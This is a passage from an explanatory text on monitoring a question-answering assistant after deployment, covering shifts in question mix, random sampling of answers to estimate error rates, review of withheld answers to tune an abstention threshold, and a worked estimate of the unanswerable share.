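Coverage can stay steady even when the mix of questions has changed. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, monitors that tracked confidence missed changes in how often each category occurred. Comparing the counts of predicted categories in batches of 50 with their usual frequencies caught 95% to 99% of these changes. An assistant that writes free text has no fixed categories, but its developers could count questions by subject instead.

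The team can detect a change in precision only by marking answers. It should draw these at random rather than rely on complaints, which come mostly from users who noticed the error. If 30 of 100 sampled answers from B are wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate is 22% to 40%, which is above the 20% measured before release. If the team runs this check every week, it should expect two or three false alarms a year at the 95% level, so it should confirm an alarm with a second sample before changing anything.

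Refusals need a separate sample. For each one, a reviewer searches the source for an answer and marks whether the withheld answer was correct, so the system should log the answers it withholds. In 50 refusals from B, the reviewer should find about 24 answerable questions and only 2 correct withheld answers. If 15 of the withheld answers were correct, the threshold would probably be too strict. If many more questions were answerable but the withheld answers were still wrong, lowering the threshold would only show users more wrong answers, and the developers should look at the search system first.

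The two samples together also give a direct estimate of the unanswerable share:

u = coverage × (unanswerable share of answered questions) + (1 − coverage) × (unanswerable share of declined questions)

For B, this is 0.5 × 4/50 + 0.5 × 26/50, or 0.30. When the share or the error rate has clearly changed, the team can add the newly marked questions to the next tuning set. Until it has enough of them, it can switch to a stricter threshold prepared in advance, as Saeed and colleagues' system does after an alarm.
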